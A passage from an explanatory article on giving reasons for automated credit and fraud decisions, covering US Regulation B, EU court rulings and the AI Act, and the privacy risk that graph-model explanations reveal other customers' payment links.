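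### What the law requires of a reason

Three sets of rules matter most here, and none of them prescribes a particular explanation method.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if their relevance is not obvious to the applicant. A plausible reason that the model did not use would be unfaithful and would fail this requirement. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

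The commentary does not require a particular method of choosing reasons. One method it accepts compares the applicant with people who scored just high enough to pass, which is a different baseline from an account with no payments. Suppose a typical account that just passes has payments like A→T and B→T but nothing like C→A. Its logit is −0.5 and T's is 1.5, so C→A, which previously ranked second, explains the whole difference and becomes the only reason.

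This rule covers only some fraud decisions. Refusing a single card payment at the checkout usually doesn't count as an adverse action, and closing an ordinary deposit account is not a credit decision. But a lender that refuses a loan because a fraud model flagged the applicant must still give reasons. A separate US law prohibits banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious-activity report, which limits what they can tell a customer in a money-laundering case.

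In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be. That kind of explanation is closer to the wording suggested for T than to a list of edge scores.

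This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court treated a credit score as such a decision where the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR has no general exemption for fraud detection, so an automatic account block could qualify. However, member states may restrict the right of access to protect criminal investigations.

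The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Its Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and to August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It is less clear whether people can already rely on Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the high-risk classification.

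### Reasons that reveal other people's links

If the bank tells T that C's payment to A raised T's risk, T learns that C paid A, even though T may never have heard of C. Removing the names doesn't help much when T has only two payers and can easily guess which one the bank means.

The bank's investigators can see the full wording, but customers should usually see less. In its explanation to T, the bank might name A's payment, which T already knows about, and describe the rest as "the recent payment history of an account that paid you". A lender can't simply leave out C→A if it was a principal reason for refusing credit. The Court addressed a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If an explanation would expose other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. That process is slow for routine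 refusals, so a lender that can't explain a decision without exposing strangers' payments has a good reason to leave those payments out of its credit model.

Explanations can reveal which nodes are linked even when they score only each node's own features. In *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026) studied such scores released with random noise added to protect privacy. They inferred the links using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The attack works because linked nodes tend to have related explanations.

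AUC measures the attack's success as the chance that it ranks a real link above a pair of nodes with no link. At a privacy budget ε of 5, where a smaller ε means more noise, the attack's AUC exceeded 0.7 on five of seven datasets. The table gives its AUC for a GCN on three of them.

| Explainer | Cora | CiteSeer | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.836 | 0.897 | 0.483 |
| Gradient | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.819 |

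GNNExplainer's scores revealed more than gradients did on the two citation networks, where linked nodes usually share a class, but less on the film dataset IMDB, where linked nodes mostly differ in class. The attack performed close to random guessing only when ε fell to about 0.1.

These results may not carry over to banks, because none of the seven datasets is a fraud graph and the explanations score features rather than edges. The attacker in the main setting also sees explanations for half of the nodes, while an ordinary customer sees one. The risk is greater if a service returns explanations on request or if many account holders pool theirs. Limiting how many explanations each user can get would reduce this risk, but it would not stop a group from sharing them.

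Sahoo and colleagues recommend an ε of at most 0.5 for meaningful protection, but adding noise makes the explanation less accurate. If we added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each Shapley value in the running example, C→A would rank above A→T about a quarter of the time. The bank would then give T the wrong main reason, and a second request could produce a different answer.
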